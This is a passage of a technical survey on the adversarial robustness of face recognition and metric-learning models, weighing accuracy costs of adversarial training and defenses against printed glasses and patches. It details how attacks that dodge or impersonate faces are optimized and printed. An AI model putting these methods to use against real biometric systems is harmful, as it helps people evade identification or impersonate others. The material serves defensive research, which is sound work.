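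Researchers disagree about how many members of the triplet to alter. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021) alters one, while Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, alter all three. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, argue that altering all three at once moves each embedding less. They alter only the anchor in one batch and only the positive and negative in the next, and report robustness scores about 4% to 5% higher than earlier methods on three image-retrieval datasets. At a border gate or a phone's login screen, the attacker usually controls only the new photograph, so altering the anchor best matches the real threat. Altering the others would matter more where an attacker can tamper with the reference photographs.

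### How training collapses

All these choices make triplets harder, which can ruin the model. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that direct min-max training on the triplet loss always diverged, possibly because the attacked images were too hard.

Hard triplets are dangerous because a network may reach a lower loss by giving every image the same embedding than by learning to tell faces apart. Zhou and Patel define hardness as H = d(a, p) − d(a, n), which runs from −2 to 2. The triplet loss is max(0, H + γ), where γ is the margin. If an attack raises H to 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.8. If every image has the same embedding, both distances are zero, so the loss is 0.2 whatever the attacker does. This useless solution has the lower loss if training can't get the loss on attacked triplets below 0.2. MTER's classification loss probably prevents this, because a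 network can't tell the people in its training set apart if they all have the same embedding.

A collapsed network can look robust. Zhou and Patel trained networks to retrieve bird photographs and measured R@1, the share of searches in which the top result shows the right kind of bird. When the attack used in training aimed for a hardness of 0, R@1 fell to 0.8%, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network. An attack designed to move the collapsed network's embeddings as far as possible moved them by 0.000. This network scored 29.7 on a combination of ten attack measures, while a working defended network with an R@1 of 38.4% scored 29.6. Reports of an embedding model's robustness should therefore include its clean accuracy.

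The remedies limit how hard the triplets may become:

- *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) pulls the positive and negative together, stops when they meet, and then trains the network to separate them. On the birds, Zhou and Patel measured an R@1 of 30.6% and a robustness score of 31.3 for this method.
- Zhou and Patel set a target for the hardness and raise it as training succeeds. With a margin of 0.2, the target is −0.2 while the loss is high and approaches 0 as the loss falls. With the same number of attack steps, this gave an R@1 of 38.0% and a robustness score of 32.4.
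- Tian and colleagues watch for collapse with a version of hardness that gives more weight to the images nearest the anchor. A positive value warns that collapse is coming, so they keep it at or below zero while they build the attack. Plain hardness, they say, reveals a collapse only after it has happened.

Even without a collapse, accuracy on clean images can fall considerably. Zhou and Patel's method lowered R@1 by about 16 points on birds and 14 on product photographs. On cars, R@1 rose slightly, from 62.5% to 63.2%, but Zhou and Patel acknowledge that their high scores on clean images come largely from a better way of sampling triplets, which the undefended network did not have.

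### Holding on to the original embeddings

Recent work starts from a trained model and tries to preserve what it already does well. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) covers place recognition, which finds a camera's location by comparing its picture with a database. This task closely resembles open-set face identification. Under an attack limited to a single color level, the paper's two models, without a defense, gave a correct top result at most 0.2% of the time.

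Kira and colleagues' method, ARAFT, attacks the ranking directly by raising the distance to the nearest correct image and lowering the distance to the nearest wrong one. When building the attack, they leave out the max(0, ·) of the usual loss. With it, a confident match would have zero loss and no gradient for the attack to follow, so training would skip the matches that most need testing.

Let f₀ be the original model, which stays frozen, and f the model in training. For a clean image x and its attacked version x′, the loss is:

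L = L_clean + λ₁ · L_rank(x′) + λ₂ · ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

L_clean is the loss of the original training, on clean images. L_rank penalizes the model unless the attacked image's hardest positive, the image of the same place with the most distant embedding, ranks above the nearest images of wrong places. It uses the hardest positive because most images would soon contribute nothing if training protected only the easiest one. The last term pulls the attacked image's embedding toward the original model's embedding of the clean image. Kira and colleagues increase the attack budget gradually and stop training if the new model's nearest neighbors overlap too little with the original's, which would indicate a collapse.

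They decided in advance to accept a loss of at most five points of clean R@1 on their validation images. Within that limit, plain adversarial training with a ranking loss produced no usable model. ARAFT reached a robust R@1 of 47.3% on one architecture and 55.3% on the other, averaged over budgets of two and four color levels. On the test sets at two levels, it matched the most robust plainly trained models while keeping about ten more points of clean R@1. At four levels, plain training was 6 to 9 points more robust.

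The original embeddings seem worth protecting in face recognition too. According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, ArcFace and CosFace models lose clean accuracy in adversarial fine-tuning because the embedding space is distorted. But ARAFT's limit on clean accuracy loss held only on images like those used to choose the model. On two test sets with very different conditions, clean accuracy fell by as much as 24 points, so a developer who used the method for face recognition would need to check clean accuracy on the cameras and people of the actual deployment.

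## What adversarial training costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training and can greatly reduce a face recognition model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. MTER lost almost no accuracy on LFW, but the adversarially trained models in RobFR, the 2020 benchmark, lost between 8 and 14 percentage points. RobFR's training methods are now several years old, so these losses are a baseline for judging later methods rather than a measure of what is possible today.

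### The RobFR baseline

Yang and colleagues tested nine defended models. Three put a filter in front of an ordinary network, using JPEG compression, a coarser color scale, or random resizing and padding. The other six use adversarial training. One uses plain PGD training, one uses TRADES, and four combine PGD training with a loss designed for faces (SphereFace, AM-Softmax, CosFace or ArcFace). All six trained on CASIA-WebFace, with nine attack steps and an ℓ∞ budget of eight color levels.

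The benchmark tests each model against FGSM and three multi-step attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) works like PGD, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) does the same but carries part of each step's direction into the next. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the decision. BIM and MIM took 20 steps, and Carlini–Wagner took 100.

The table compares ordinary training on the IResNet50 architecture with adversarial training. Accuracy is for clean LFW pairs, in percent. The last two columns give the median change, in color levels, that BIM needed to dodge recognition. ℓ2 is the root-mean-square change per value.

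| Loss and method | Clean accuracy | Dodging, ℓ∞ | Dodging, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, PGD training | 99.6 → 91.3 | 1.66 → 10.34 | 0.84 → 2.37 |
| Softmax, TRADES | 99.6 → 91.0 | 1.66 → 10.59 | 0.84 → 2.70 |
| SphereFace, PGD training | 99.6 → 88.9 | 1.50 → 9.88 | 0.77 → 1.72 |
| AM-Softmax, PGD training | 99.2 → 85.0 | 1.41 → 9.88 | 0.77 → 2.31 |
| CosFace, PGD training | 99.7 → 86.2 | 1.78 → 9.83 | 0.91 → 2.30 |
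| ArcFace, PGD training | 99.7 → 87.7 | 1.72 → 9.89 | 0.86 → 2.16 |

Adversarial training greatly increased robustness under ℓ∞. Dodging required 5.5 to 7 times as much change as before, and impersonation required 10.0 to 12.7 levels instead of 0.9 to 1.4. The medians were above the training budget of eight levels, so fewer than half of the BIM attacks succeeded within that budget. The filters kept clean accuracy at 99.4% to 99.6%, but BIM dodging attacks could defeat them with changes of 2.0 to 4.6 levels. Against JPEG compression, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed no more change than against an undefended model.

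The loss functions designed for faces reduced accuracy more than plain PGD training did and brought no clear gain against dodging. A likely reason is that they already give the network a harder task. The ranking of the four means little, though. AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same formula, but their defended models differ by 1.2 points, so some of the variation must come from settings or chance.

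*Face-Off* (2020), a study of photo cloaks, also found lower clean accuracy after adversarial training in every case it tested.

### Why the protection shrinks under ℓ2

Under ℓ2, the dodger needed only 2.2 to 3.2 times as much change as before. The three-pixel system from earlier, with weights (3, −1, 0.5), shows how this can happen. An ℓ∞ attacker's damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and an ℓ2 attacker's damage depends on the square root of the summed squares. Suppose training removes the two small weights:

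ℓ∞ damage per unit of change: 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, falling to 3

ℓ2 damage per unit of change: √(9 + 1 + 0.25) = 3.2, falling to 3

The first attacker loses a third of its power, but the second loses only 6% because it was already concentrating on the large weight. An ℓ2 attacker can also change individual color values by more than the limit used in training. A root-mean-square change of 2.3 levels is enough to change 1% of the values by 23 levels each, almost three times that limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the robustness carries over to ℓ2 attacks but is weaker.

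### How much of the gap comes from training data

Yang and colleagues name the training set for the defended models but not for the undefended ones. If the undefended models were trained on a larger dataset, some of the gap in clean accuracy would come from the extra data.

The choice of training data probably explains little of the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarially trained models. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* lists an ordinary SphereFace model trained on CASIA-WebFace at 99.42% on LFW, and Zhong and Deng reached 99.5% with ArcFace on the same training data. ArcFace trained on MS1M, which has nearly 12 times as many images, reached 99.83%. These networks also differ in architecture, but the results suggest that the choice of data accounts for about half a point of the 8 to 14 point gap. The effect of more data on an adversarially trained model could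 be different, since learning to resist attacks may take more examples than learning to recognize faces.

### What the loss means at a strict threshold

The LFW test has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. A model with 99.6% accuracy makes 24 mistakes on them, and one with 91.3% accuracy makes 522. These figures understate the problem for a bank or a border agency, because Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold to maximize accuracy, which counts accepting a stranger as no worse than rejecting the owner. An operator who cares about security sets a stricter threshold, and the defended model then rejects far more genuine matches.

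To estimate how fast the gap grows, suppose the similarity scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. The clean accuracy then determines the distance s between their centers, which is 5.50 standard deviations for a model with 99.7% accuracy and 2.72 for one with 91.3%. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the average score of different-person pairs, the model accepts a share Φ(s − z) of same-person pairs, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

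| False accept rate | z | Genuine pairs accepted, 99.7% model | Genuine pairs accepted, 91.3% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3.09 | 99.2% | 35.5% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 77.1% | 2.1% |

An 8.4-point difference in accuracy becomes a 64-point difference at one in 1,000. Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, but measurements on real models show a similar pattern. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested four adversarially trained IResNet50 models from the RobFR library on LFW. The middle columns use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

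| Model | Genuine pairs accepted | False accept rate | Genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ArcFace | 84.2% | 7.2% | 38.9% |
| PGD training, CosFace | 84.0% | 9.7% | 28.5% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 59.5% | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 88.5% | 8.7% | 51.9% |

At the strict threshold, these models would reject between 481 and 872 of every 1,000 legitimate users. At the lenient threshold, comparing a stranger's photograph with 1,000 people on file would produce between 72 and 166 false matches on average. For comparison, the undefended ResNet in *StyleAT* accepted 99.1% of genuine pairs from LFW at a false accept rate of 1%.

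These losses also undermine the robustness figures. RobFR measured dodging at lenient thresholds, where a defended model still accepts most genuine pairs. At a stricter threshold, with a false accept rate of 0.1%, the ArcFace model with TRADES fails to match 87% of genuine pairs, so someone trying to avoid recognition would usually succeed without altering the image. Impersonation is harder at that threshold, but partly because the model accepts so few pairs, genuine or not.

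The four defended models may lose accuracy because they place different people's embeddings much closer together than ordinary models do. To keep false accepts at 0.1%, they need cosine similarity thresholds between 0.48 and 0.92, while *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* puts typical thresholds for ordinary open-source models at around 0.2. This crowding resembles a mild form of the collapse that can ruin triplet training.

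LFW is also too small to measure accuracy at the strictest false accept rates. It has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a false accept rate of 0.1% depends on three pairs, and 3,000 pairs are too few to estimate a rate of one in a million.

### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

The RobFR losses might come from immature training methods or from the task itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some tasks no method can avoid a loss. Their argument has four premises:

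1. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every feature that helps to predict the label, however slightly.
2. Many weak features together can predict the label better than a single strong one.
3. An attacker can shift every weak feature a little, which reverses what they jointly indicate but hardly affects the strong feature.
4. No other feature is both more accurate than the strong one and hard to shift.

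If all four hold, a network can reach the highest clean accuracy only by relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

Suppose a network has to tell photographs of Anna from photographs of Maria. One strong feature, perhaps the shape of the face, has the value +1 for Anna and −1 for Maria and is right 95% of the time. There are also 100 weak features, such as faint details of skin texture. Each averages 0.05 for Anna and −0.05 for Maria, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2, and they vary independently. A single weak feature is right only about 60% of the time, but averaging all 100 shrinks the spread tenfold:

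average of the weak features for Anna: 0.05, with a spread of 0.2/√100 = 0.02

share of Anna's photographs with an average above zero: Φ(0.05/0.02) = Φ(2.5) = 99.4%

An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.1 can now lower every weak feature in Anna's photograph:

average after the attack: 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05

share still above zero: Φ(−2.5) = 0.6%

The same shift moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.9, so it still points to Anna and is right 95% of the time. A network that uses only this feature loses 4.4 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack rises from 0.6% to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in such a task, ordinary training makes a simple linear classifier rely on the weak features, while adversarial training makes it rely on the strong one.

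Their main theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier errs on a share δ of clean images, its robust accuracy is at most:

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the error rate on clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

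The factor of 19 comes from photographs in which the strong feature points to Anna and the weak features point to Maria. About 50 of 1,000 clean photographs of Maria fit this description, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. About 950 of 1,000 attacked photographs of Anna also fit it. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so it gives both the same answer. Answering "Anna" instead of "Maria" gets the 950 attacked photographs right and the 50 clean ones wrong, which is 19 correct answers under attack for each mistake on a clean photograph.

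More training data can't remove this conflict, because it exists even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the features. Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues on digits and object photographs fit the theory. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most clearly on the digits, because the attacked images acted like extra data. As the training set grew, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones. Mixing clean images into the training batches didn't prevent this.

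*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that among 18 ordinary ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Yang and colleagues did not find this pattern among ordinary face models. The least accurate of their 15 models, the public SphereFace network at 98.2%, was the easiest to dodge with BIM under ℓ∞, and a CosFace model at 99.7% was the hardest. However, their models span only 1.5 points of accuracy and none had adversarial training, so this doesn't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness at much higher levels of robustness.

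### Does the conflict apply to faces?

The theorem is sound, but it applies to face recognition only if its premises hold there. The first three are plausible for any neural network that takes pixels as input. The fourth is the weakest, because people seem to recognize faces both accurately and robustly. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* describes an accuracy of 97.35% on LFW as approaching human level, and noise of eight color levels hardly affects what people see. If people still reach about 97% with such noise, a system that resists it need not fall to 91%.

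The comparison with human judges is imperfect, because they may recognize public figures or use hair and background. Tsipras and colleagues also reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. This could explain a loss of two or three points on LFW, from above 99% to human level, but not why RobFR's defended models fell well below human level. That shortfall is more likely due to the data, the training objective or the network.

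### More data, better objectives and larger networks

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, analyze a different mathematical model, in which the images of each class scatter around an average that the network has to estimate. A classifier can be both robust and accurate in this model, but finding one takes more examples than ordinary classification does. They prove that unlabeled images can supply the extra examples, and that the number needed grows with the square root of the number of input values. That square root is 194 for a 112 × 112 color image, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The result doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the two models make different assumptions about the available features.

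RobFR tested adversarial training with little data by current standards. It used CASIA-WebFace, which has about half a million photographs, while *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* lists a public collection, WebFace260M, with 260 million photographs of four million people. More data might not help, because larger datasets usually contain more people to tell apart, and MTER was least robust on the dataset with the most people.

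Face recognition results more directly support using a better training objective to preserve ordinary accuracy. Against the PGD-trained model in RobFR, the median impersonation attack needed a change of 10.2 levels, so nearly half of the attacks succeeded at ten levels. At the same budget, attacks on Zhong and Deng's MTER models that were trained on one dataset succeeded at a similar rate, between 27% and 61%. Yet these models kept an accuracy of 99.5% to 99.8% on LFW, compared with 91.3% for the PGD model. MTER starts from a trained network and keeps a loss on clean images, and both probably help.

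This comparison somewhat favors MTER, because its attackers faced a stricter threshold, which makes impersonation harder. A model can also score near the maximum on LFW and still have lost accuracy at strict thresholds. Zhong and Deng say their method may sacrifice some recognition performance. Still, a difference of more than eight points suggests that much of the loss in RobFR was avoidable.

Recent research on general image classification, not face recognition, traces the cause to particular training images. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 and measured how far attacks moved its outputs. Successful attacks moved the outputs further than failed ones in ordinary networks, but less far than failed ones after adversarial training. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network has already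 learned to keep its outputs steady on these images, perhaps too well, and fails because its decision boundary lies too close to them. Their method trains the network to change its outputs in proportion to the attack, so that half the alteration produces half the change. They report that this improves both clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues studied images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change how the network classified them. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitably weakened attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on other images made the network much less robust. Their method therefore uses a smaller fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also makes two variants of each image, attacks both, and blends the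 attacked versions. The network is trained to match its answer for the blend to the average of its answers for the two clean variants, weighted by each variant's share of the blend. On the same three datasets, they report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than 14 earlier methods.

These results show that the loss of ordinary accuracy isn't fixed, at least for classifiers. Developers can't apply the methods directly to face verification, though, because both let a network's internal response to an image change under attack as long as the label stays the same, while verification depends on how far the embedding moves. A smaller attack budget near the boundary is easier to adapt, for example by using weaker attacks on same-person pairs that barely pass the threshold, but developers would have to confirm the benefit on face pairs.

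Two results bear on larger networks, but neither measures how much clean accuracy a larger face network would keep after adversarial training. Yang and colleagues tested CosFace-loss networks trained without a defense. An attacker could dodge the five small ones, with 1.2 to 3.8 million weights, using changes of 1.2 to 1.4 levels. Dodging the two with more than 40 million weights took changes of 1.6 and 1.8 levels, so the larger networks were slightly more robust even without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training on digits needs extra capacity to work at all.

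### Unequal costs between groups

Some groups of people can lose much more accuracy than the average suggests. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* notes that more than 75% of the photographs in LFW show Caucasian faces. If a defended model scored 95% on three quarters of the pairs and 80% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 91%, close to what RobFR reports for PGD training. RobFR gives no results by demographic group, so we can't tell from it whether the loss is uneven in this way.

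There is some reason to suspect that it is. MS1MV3, a common training set for face recognition, is also more than 75% Caucasian, and ordinary models agree less about faces that are rare in such data. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* used PGD to attack one ordinary model and tried the altered images on a second. With the larger of two limits on how much an image could be altered, 87.6% of the images fooled the second model on LFW, but only 5.3% did on FairFace, a set with more than 75% non-Caucasian faces. The first model was fooled almost every time on both sets. The paper attributes the difference to the two models arranging the less familiar faces differently.

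It is unclear from theory which groups would lose the most accuracy. Groups with few training photographs could lose more, because robust learning may need more examples than ordinary learning. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce, so these groups could benefit instead.

A useful test would compare the same model before and after adversarial training and report genuine and false accept rates for each demographic group at one shared threshold, not just each group's overall accuracy. If training moves one group's embeddings closer together than another's, the model will more often match strangers within that group to each other, even if the false accept rate for the whole population stays at 0.1%.

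## Training against printed glasses and patches

The attacks used in training so far spread faint noise over the whole picture. Someone walking past a camera can't add such noise because he has no access to the image file. He can only change what the camera sees, for example by wearing printed glasses or a sticker. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack digital if it alters pixels after the camera has captured the image, and physical if it alters the scene beforehand. In many studies of physical attacks, researchers only simulate the attack by pasting the glasses or sticker into an image file. In others, they print the object and photograph a person wearing it, usually in a laboratory. Only a few studies test the attack on a complete product such as a phone's face unlock.

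### Glasses that survive the printer and the camera

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), showed why faint noise fails when printed. Their whole-face noise fooled the recognizer every time and changed each pixel by only 1.7 levels on average. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, about 13 times as much. They therefore confined the attack to the frames of glasses, where the colors could change as much as necessary. The frames cover 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 3,300 pixels.

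The attacker computes one pattern r for a whole set X of his own photographs, so that it still works when he moves his head. For impersonation, the pattern minimizes:

Σ over x in X of L(x + r, target) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

L is the classification loss for the person the attacker wants to impersonate. TV (total variation) is large when neighboring pixels differ sharply, which a camera would not capture faithfully. NPS (the non-printability score) is large when the pattern contains colors that the printer can't produce. The program takes up to 300 gradient steps. At each step, it shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses never sit in exactly the same place.

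Three of the researchers stuck the printed patterns, which cost about $0.22 each, onto real frames and wore them in a room without outside windows. They attacked one network trained to recognize ten people and another trained to recognize 143. In five of the six combinations of wearer and network, the wearer avoided recognition in 97% to 100% of the photographs. Impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100% of photographs, depending on the wearer and the target.

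In the sixth combination, the wearer of the standard frames never dodged recognition by the ten-person network. He was the only one of the ten who had worn glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to dodge recognition in 80% of photographs.

A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019; first appeared in 2018), trains a generator to draw the patterns. The generator learned from 16,680 images of real frame designs, and its training signal rewards designs both for looking real and for fooling the recognizer. Average impersonation success rose from 31% with earlier methods to about 70%.

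The recognizers in the follow-up had already been trained on photographs with ordinary generated glasses. For a network that recognized 143 people, this training reduced the misidentification rate for faces wearing ordinary glasses from 26.9% to less than 5%. This was ordinary data augmentation, and the network remained vulnerable to glasses designed to fool it.

### Noise-trained networks against glasses

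In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether training on faint noise also protects against glasses. They used the frames from 2016 but only simulated them on image files. They argue that this makes the test harder for the defense, since a simulated attacker controls every pixel exactly and doesn't have to deal with printing or viewing angle.

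Wu and colleagues trained a network to tell ten people apart, using 300 to 500 photographs of each. Without a defense, it identified 98.94% of the test photographs correctly. The attacker knew the network and tried to avoid being recognized. The best defense tested, PGD training with a budget of eight color levels, kept accuracy below 40% under strong attacks and reduced clean accuracy to below 70%. They put the loss of clean accuracy at about 20%, but measured from 98.94% it is at least 29 points.

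Training with a budget of 16 levels made no progress unless the budget started at four levels and doubled in stages. The networks trained in stages kept much more of their accuracy on clean images but were far less robust to glasses. Randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and picks the most common prediction, did worse still, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

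The training did work against faint noise, the attack it was designed for. A network trained in stages on noise of up to eight levels scored 96.2% on clean photographs and 69.4% under 20-step noise of eight levels, while the undefended network scored 0% under the same noise. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between the faint noise used in training and the glasses used in the attack.

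Neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 budgets suit printed glasses well. Glasses can turn a black pixel white, so an ℓ∞ budget that includes them has to be 255 levels, which also lets the attacker replace the whole photograph with someone else's. An ℓ2 budget is not much better. If the frames change 6.5% of the values by 100 levels each, the root-mean-square change is 100 × √0.065, or about 25 levels. An attacker with this budget could also change every value in the image by 25 levels, which is more than the 16 at which direct training had already failed.

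Training with a small budget also does not discourage a network from relying on one part of the face. Suppose a match score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the absolute weights add up to 1, and a genuine match clears the threshold by 10. Network A puts all its weight on the area under the glasses frames, while network B spreads its weight evenly over the image.

| Attack | Loss of score, network A | Loss of score, network B |
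|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8 levels everywhere | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Glasses with changes of 100 levels | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 0.065 = 6.5 |

Both networks survive the noise, so noise training has no reason to prefer B. Only B survives the glasses.

### Training on the most damaging rectangle

Glasses, stickers and patches all cover a limited, connected part of the image, or a few such parts. Wu and colleagues therefore train on a simple stand-in, a rectangle that can go anywhere and contain anything. They call the method defense against occlusion attacks (DOA). For each training photograph, the program does the following:

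1. Slide a plain gray rectangle across the photograph in steps of five pixels, compute the loss at each position, and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Fill the rectangle by PGD, with 30 steps of eight levels or 50 steps of four. Each value may change by up to 127.5 levels, which from mid-gray reaches both black and white.
3. Keep the true label and update the weights on the altered photograph.

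The rectangles measured 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels, about 10% of the image. Training took five passes through the data (epochs). Since any misidentification counts as a successful attack, the developer doesn't need to guess whom an attacker might want to impersonate.

Finding the position takes most of the computation. A 100 × 50 rectangle fits in nearly 900 places at five-pixel spacing, and the program has to run the network once for each. Wu and colleagues also tried a shortcut. The program computes the pixel gradients once, sums their squares inside every possible rectangle, and tries the gray rectangle only in the 30 places with the highest sums. The shortcut made the network slightly less robust to glasses.

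Wu and colleagues report DOA's accuracy against the glasses only as curves. DOA was much more accurate than noise training and smoothing, and the shape of the rectangle hardly mattered as long as PGD took enough steps. They give exact figures for a square adversarial patch at a random position. The table shows these accuracies in percent, with DOA using the exhaustive search and 50 PGD steps.

| Training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
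|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Noise, in stages up to 16 levels | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| DOA, 100 × 50 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| DOA, 70 × 70 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

Noise training made the network more vulnerable to small patches. With a patch covering 5% of the image, its accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 80.7% for the undefended network. Perhaps noise training makes a network rely less on faint detail and more on strong contrasts, which a patch can easily add, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

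DOA held up against patches 1.5 times the size of its training rectangles but failed against patches 2.5 times their size. A face mask covers much more than a tenth of the face, so these results are weak evidence of how DOA would perform against masks.

DOA didn't reduce clean accuracy on faces, whereas noise training often did. This fits the argument by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness lowers clean accuracy when an attacker can shift every weak feature at once. An attacker confined to a tenth of the image can't do that, and the rest of the face still identifies the person. On traffic signs, however, the DOA version that best resisted stickers scored 92.5% on clean images, down from 98.7%.

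These results come from an easy setting for the defense. The attacker made one patch pattern from 27 photographs and used it on everyone, which is weaker than computing a new pattern for each photograph. The network also had to distinguish only ten people, all of whom were in its training data.

### Random rectangles for comparing strangers

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, trained on rectangles for the harder task of comparing people the network has never seen. Their attack picks a random rectangle covering 2% to 20% of the image, rather than searching for the worst position, and fills it using ten PGD steps that move the embedding.

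Adversarial training with pairs of real photographs failed, because the loss on new people soon began to rise while the training loss kept falling. Arvinte and colleagues point out that two photographs of different people usually differ in pose as well. A network can use the pose to tell them apart even when a patch covers the eyes, so it learns little about the faces.

Their remedy is an image generator that handles a person's identity separately from everything else in the picture. Take a photograph x of Anna and a photograph t of Maria. The generator makes y, a reconstruction of Anna's photograph, and u, a picture of Anna with Maria's pose, hair and background. With E for the embedding and a margin m of 10, the loss is:

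‖E(x) − E(y)‖² + max(0, m − ‖E(t) − E(u)‖²)

The attack adds one rectangle to x to push it away from y, and another to t to pull it toward u. It leaves the generated pictures unaltered. Since t and u differ mainly in whose face they show, the network has to use the face to tell them apart.

Arvinte and colleagues tested impersonation on 27 people the network hadn't seen. They report a score called AU-ROC, the chance that the network rates a random same-person pair as more similar than a random different-person pair. A perfect network scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The percentages in the table show how much of the image each attack covers.

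| Training | Clean | Glasses, 2.6% | Square in the worst place, 2.5% | Eye patch, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs, no attack | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Real pairs, random rectangles | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA with ten candidate positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Generated pairs, random rectangles | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

The generator and the attack are both necessary. The method beats DOA by only 0.01 to 0.03, and with 27 test people, part of that lead could be chance. Training took 11 hours, compared with 25 for DOA, but the generator took another 14, so a developer saves time only by reusing the generator for later models.

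Dodging remained a serious weakness of both methods. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, the new method withstood 25.2% of dodging attacks and DOA withstood 19.8%. Dodging is probably harder to stop because a dodger, unlike an impersonator, can move the embedding in any direction. Wu and colleagues had reported much better results for DOA against dodging, but their classifier only had to tell ten known people apart.

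### Real glasses in front of an infrared camera

Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), printed the glasses and wore them to attack a network defended with DOA. They studied face recognition with near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark and which Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello use. Researchers had thought such systems might be harder to fool, because near-infrared images vary less with lighting and have one channel instead of three. The networks in the study compare an infrared photograph with ordinary photographs of the people on file and pick the most similar one.

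The attack adapts the 2016 method to infrared. The printer and camera could reproduce only gray levels from about 40 to 180, so the program penalizes anything outside that range. It also averages the attack over small shifts, rotations, changes of scale and random noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes this as the standard way to make attacks that work on physical objects. The frames cover 8% of the image.

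Cohen and Sharif made the defended network by fine-tuning LightCNN-DVG, the most accurate design they tested, with DOA for ten epochs. Its clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.80% to 99.56%. In the physical test, three people each wore printed glasses for ten photographs per attack. Cohen and Sharif report average success rates of 77.77% for impersonation and 98.33% for dodging, against 36.66% and 96.66% for the defended network. But those averages cover all six networks in the study, including the defended one. A comparison of LightCNN-DVG with and without DOA is fairer:

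| Attack | Success without DOA | Success with DOA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated impersonation | 91.0% | 52.7% |
| Simulated dodging | 100% | 100% |
| Printed glasses, impersonation | 96.7% | 36.7% |
| Printed glasses, dodging | 100% | 96.7% |

On this comparison DOA helped more against impersonation than the overall averages suggest, and it was nearly useless against dodging.

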